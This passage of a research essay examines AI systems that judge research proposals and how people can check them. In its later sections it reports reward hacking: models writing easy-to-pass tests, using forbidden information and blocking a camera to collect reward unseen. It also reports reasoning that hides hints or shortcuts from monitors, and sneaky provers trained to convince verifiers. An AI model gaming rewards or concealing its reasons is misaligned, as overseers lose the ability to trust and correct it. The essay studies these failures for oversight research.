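The control would learn the format of the task but nothing about which ideas are good, so any advantage over it would have to come from the labels' content. For small language-model experiments, the two kinds of label might cost about the same, very roughly $8,000–16,000 for 2,000 of either at the prices given earlier. If the experiments were more expensive, the researchers should also compare versions trained with equal budgets, in which case the expert-trained version would get many more labels.

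Each version would need several training runs. If scores vary between runs by as much as the difference the researchers want to detect, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 16 runs per version, or 64 in total. Gong and colleagues' largest locally trained judge took eight GPU-hours to train. At that rate, 64 runs would take about 500 GPU-hours, which a university laboratory could provide.

For the test, the researchers could collect 300 new proposals, some from another field, and have each version of the AI system and a panel of humans choose 30 each. They would then run all 300, so that they could score every selection against the same results and see which successful proposals each had missed. Someone other than the participants should set the success thresholds.

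This design would work for proposals that share a metric. To test the choice of questions, the researchers would also need experts to judge which findings were worth having, without knowing who chose the questions, and perhaps again several years later. To test idea generators, they could adapt a study that Kanke proposes, in which agents and human researchers get the same budget to divide among their own ideas and can change their plans after the first results.

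Suppose the outcome-trained version did better than the expert-trained one in the familiar field but worse on the proposals from another field. It would then have learned mostly rules of thumb specific to the familiar field, while the expert-trained version would have learned something more general from the experts' ratings.

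## Whether people can understand and check the directions chosen

A judge that is better than experts will sometimes recommend experiments they would reject. The experts then have to work out whether they missed something, the judge made a mistake, or it learned to exploit a flaw in its training metric.

Suppose the judge picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time and a panel of experts does so 60% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 45% of pairs, and the judge will be right in 69% of those disagreements. A laboratory that could tell who was right in each disagreement would pick the better proposal 91% of the time, compared with 77% if it always followed the judge. Checking the judge is therefore valuable even when the judge is clearly more accurate than the people checking it.

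### Judges that explain their choices

Having trained judges give reasons has usually made them less accurate so far, although it is the obvious remedy. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write several explanations for each training pair, discarded those that led to the wrong winner, and fine-tuned the model on one of the remaining explanations for each pair. Its accuracy was about 48%, whether they chose the explanation at random or had a language model choose it. The model scored 51.4% before fine-tuning and 77.0% when fine-tuned on the correct answers alone.

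Wen and colleagues suspect that the explanations were often unsound because the model started near chance. A simple calculation supports this. If a model has a sound reason for its answer on 10% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it is right 55% of the time, but only 18% of its correct answers have a sound reason behind them. If it has a sound reason on 80% of pairs, 89% of its correct answers do. So keeping only the explanations that reach the right answer works much better for a model that is already good at the task.

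Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which lets a model try out its own explanations. The model gained 3 points for a correct answer, lost 3 for a wrong one, and gained or lost up to 1 point for formatting. The reward didn't depend on whether the explanation made sense.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Main test | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
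| Correct answers only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% | None |
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% | Missing or repetitive |
| Example explanations, then reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% | Coherent |
| Example explanations, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% | Short and often superficial |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model stopped writing explanations partway through training. When the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Training it first on a small set of explanations taken from papers solved this under DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, another variant, the explanations got shorter, and the model sometimes chose an idea for being "more recent" even though the descriptions contained no dates.

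Producing coherent explanations lowered scores on the main test by about 6 points. Some of the models trained to reason did better on outside tests, but the two that did best on Wen and colleagues' pairs gave the least useful explanations. The better results on outside tests therefore don't seem to come from reasons a person could use.

Gong and colleagues found a larger gap when models predicted journal tiers in management research. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing scored 40.3%, compared with 55.0–59.2% for models trained to answer directly. On pitches where the reasoning model's explanation matched its final answer, it did nearly as well as the direct models, though those pitches may have been easier. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, scored 31.2% with extensive reasoning and 32.3% without it across 1,520 pitches in eight fields.

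Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is tacit, so judges lose some of it when they put it into words. If they are right, explaining judgments will continue to make them less accurate wherever experts judge by overall impression. But weak models could explain the evidence so far about as well. Wen and colleagues' model started near chance, Mule and colleagues' had only 8 billion parameters, and Gong and colleagues tried one reinforcement learning setup in one field. More reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on Mule and colleagues' test from 57.7% to 61.1%, and it also helped Claude Fable 5 on TASTE. A fair test would train a current frontier model twice on the same experimental results, once to explain its judgments and once to judge without explaining.

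### Explanations that hide the real reason

An AI's explanation may be coherent but have little to do with how it reached its answer. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, summarised in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An AI that judges research could similarly write about sample sizes when it actually chose a direction because the topic was fashionable.

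Researchers can test the judge's explanation for its choice by editing the proposal. If the explanation is that the experiment has a large sample, they can halve the sample size in the text and see whether the score falls. They can also change features that the explanation leaves out, such as an expensive instrument. The method doesn't rely on the explanation being true, but it can only reveal the influence of features that somebody thinks to change.

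Written reasoning can still help people catch cheating. In an OpenAI test described by Naru News, an AI monitor caught 60% of one kind of cheating when it saw only a model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning.

That benefit can disappear if training penalizes what the model writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

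If the 26% increase applies to the same set of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The model mostly learned to mention a smaller share of its shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training signal didn't depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the incident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

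The same could happen to a model that judges research. If reviewers penalize explanations that mention a laboratory's prestige, the model may keep favouring prestigious laboratories but omit prestige from its explanations. A developer who wants polished explanations should probably score only a separate final report during training, not the model's working notes.

### Training models to be easier to check

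*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train for checkable explanations, using school mathematics. The researchers first trained a model only to reach correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

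Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover, in its "helpful" role, earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In its "sneaky" role, the prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
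4. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions.

Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover and reject every incorrect solution that a sneaky prover could write. In practice, the helpful prover's solutions ended up about as easy for people to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, at 60% versus 80% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026).

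The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked. One ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form. The pair answered 56.9% of test problems correctly, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues'. The single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

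Their rewriting model also had to match only the solver's final answer, not its reasoning. That is more acceptable in mathematics, where a proof can be valid however the answer was found, than in research forecasting, where a sensible argument for an experiment doesn't establish that the experiment will work. If the judge made its choice because of a flaw in the metric, a separate model could still write a reasonable case for that choice.

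Better models don't necessarily write reasoning that weaker ones can follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how often two small models could finish a problem when given the opening part of a larger model's reasoning. Across 12 larger models, accuracy correlated at −0.39 with how much the reasoning helped. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was among the three most accurate, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow.

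Developers could adapt the prover-verifier game to research by using pairs of ideas whose results are already known. The helpful prover would argue for the idea that had the better results, and the sneaky prover would argue for the other. This would be harder than in mathematics, because the error in a bad proof is in its text, while an experiment can fail for a reason that neither argument mentions.

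### Approving each step

Another approach is to supervise how a system reaches its choice. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for building AI systems from steps that people can understand and check, instead of training the whole system on its final results. Among other reasons, they say that results are scarce in long-term tasks and that a system trained on results may game them.

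A judge built this way might look for earlier failures, estimate the likely effect, check the sample size and calculate the cost. A researcher could check each step even if they couldn't rank thirty proposals unaided. However, some good judgment may not break down into steps, a problem Gong and colleagues also see in written reasoning.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for everything that follows:

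*credit for step t* = *r_t* + *r_(t+1)* + … + *r_T*

Here *r_t* is the reward measured at step *t*, and *T* is the last step. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be:

*credit for step t* = *r_t* + *approval_t*

The overseer can still consider long-term effects, but the model isn't rewarded for a plan whose benefit the overseer doesn't recognise. Suppose a research agent chooses a test and then develops a method that has to pass it. Ordinary training rewards the agent for choosing an easy test. MONA rewards the choice only if the overseer thinks the test is good.

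Farquhar and colleagues tried almost exactly this with a language model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. In a loan-decision task, ordinary training led the model to send itself information it wasn't supposed to use. In a simple simulated world, it led an agent to block a camera so that it could collect extra reward unseen. MONA prevented all three behaviors. These are small demonstrations with automated overseers, and MONA doesn't stop a model from gaming the reward within a single step.

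The main objection to training on approval is partly right. An overseer may reject a good idea for the same reasons that an expert would never have proposed it, so human judgement may still limit the model. But people can recognise some good ideas that they wouldn't think of. Suppose researchers would propose a strange but excellent experiment once in a thousand attempts, but would approve it half the time if a model proposed it with a clear argument and a pilot result. A model trained on approval could learn to propose it often, while a model trained to imitate them almost never would. If researchers approved the experiment only 5% of the time, and ordinary ideas 50% of the time, training would teach the model to stop proposing it.

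The limit then becomes what people can recognise, which is a higher limit but may still be too low. In Wen and colleagues' test, panels of researchers picked the winning method only about half the time. Bad guidance can also make a capable system perform worse. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that plausible but wrong advice from users cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on a set of computer tasks from 67.4% to 36.0%. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss.

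A laboratory can reduce the problem by having overseers approve experiments based only on whether they are safe, affordable and fair tests, and using *r_t* to measure success. The overseers' blind spots would then matter mainly for benefits that appear several steps later, where gaming is also hardest to detect.

### Checks that don't require understanding

People can also trust a judge on its record, as they trust a weather forecast without following the calculations. The simplest way to build that record is to register forecasts before the experiments run, as the agents in rTaste did, so that nobody can reinterpret them afterwards.

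Suppose the judge predicts that half of a set of unusual ideas will succeed, while experts predict 20%. The laboratory tests 17 of them and will trust the judge on such ideas if at least seven succeed. The judge has an 83% chance of passing this test if its prediction is right, but only about a 4% chance if the experts' prediction is right. Someone other than the judge should define success.

The record has to cover the cases where the judge and the experts disagree. Suppose a judge is right on 85 of 90 choices that experts also favour, and on 5 of 10 that they oppose. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it does no better than chance when the experts disagree with it.

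The confidence of Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models was a good guide to whether their answers were correct. They were right an average of 94.6% of the time on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. One model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 63 points for GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues also tested management experts, whose confidence didn't distinguish their correct answers from their mistakes. But the models were predicting journal tiers, so the result shows that their confidence was reliable for predicting editors' decisions and doesn't show that it would be for predicting whether an experiment would work.

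Good calibration also may not carry over to new kinds of input. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches for management articles, the accuracy of their fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while that of the larger GPT-4.1, also fine-tuned, fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A laboratory should therefore be cautious about using a model's record on ordinary proposals to justify an unusual one.

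Independent replication catches coding errors, lucky runs and results that depend on one team's setup. It doesn't catch a bad metric, because a second team using the same metric will get the same misleading result.

**Held-out experiments** are better for that purpose. After a system improves one score, a separate team measures the same goal in a different way, with data the system has never seen. Chen and colleagues used hidden benchmarks this way in their alignment experiments. But hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use. If a laboratory checks 20 useless methods and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

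### When results take years

All of these checks depend on results, and results are scarce in slow fields. If each of the 17 experiments above took six months, a laboratory would need eight and a half years to run them one after another, or six months if it could run them all at once.

Developers could get an answer sooner by testing the judge on past research. They could train it only on records up to 2015, have it forecast the results of later experiments, and score it immediately. Gong and colleagues ran a limited version of this test. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of articles from after June 2025 in the correct tier, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent articles. Some of the older model's taste still applied, but it predicted the top tier about 50% too often because standards had risen. The underlying model had probably read writing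 from after 2020, which makes the test easier than a real forecast. A clean test would need a model whose entire training stopped at the earlier date.

Laboratories can also register forecasts of early results, such as whether a drug reaches its target in cells within six months. Other teams can replicate these results long before the full study ends, which would show whether the judge was wrong about the first steps. A project can pass every early test and still fail, but funding it in stages limits the loss.

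Fields where experimental results take a long time have to rely most on explanations and step-by-step approval, which are available from the first day. There is little evidence, though, that these help people choose better experiments. This problem is greatest for safeguards against future AI systems, where nobody can yet score the judge's forecasts. Researchers can replicate today's tests and repeat them with hidden scenarios, but deciding whether to trust the judge still depends on people being able to find mistakes in its argument.
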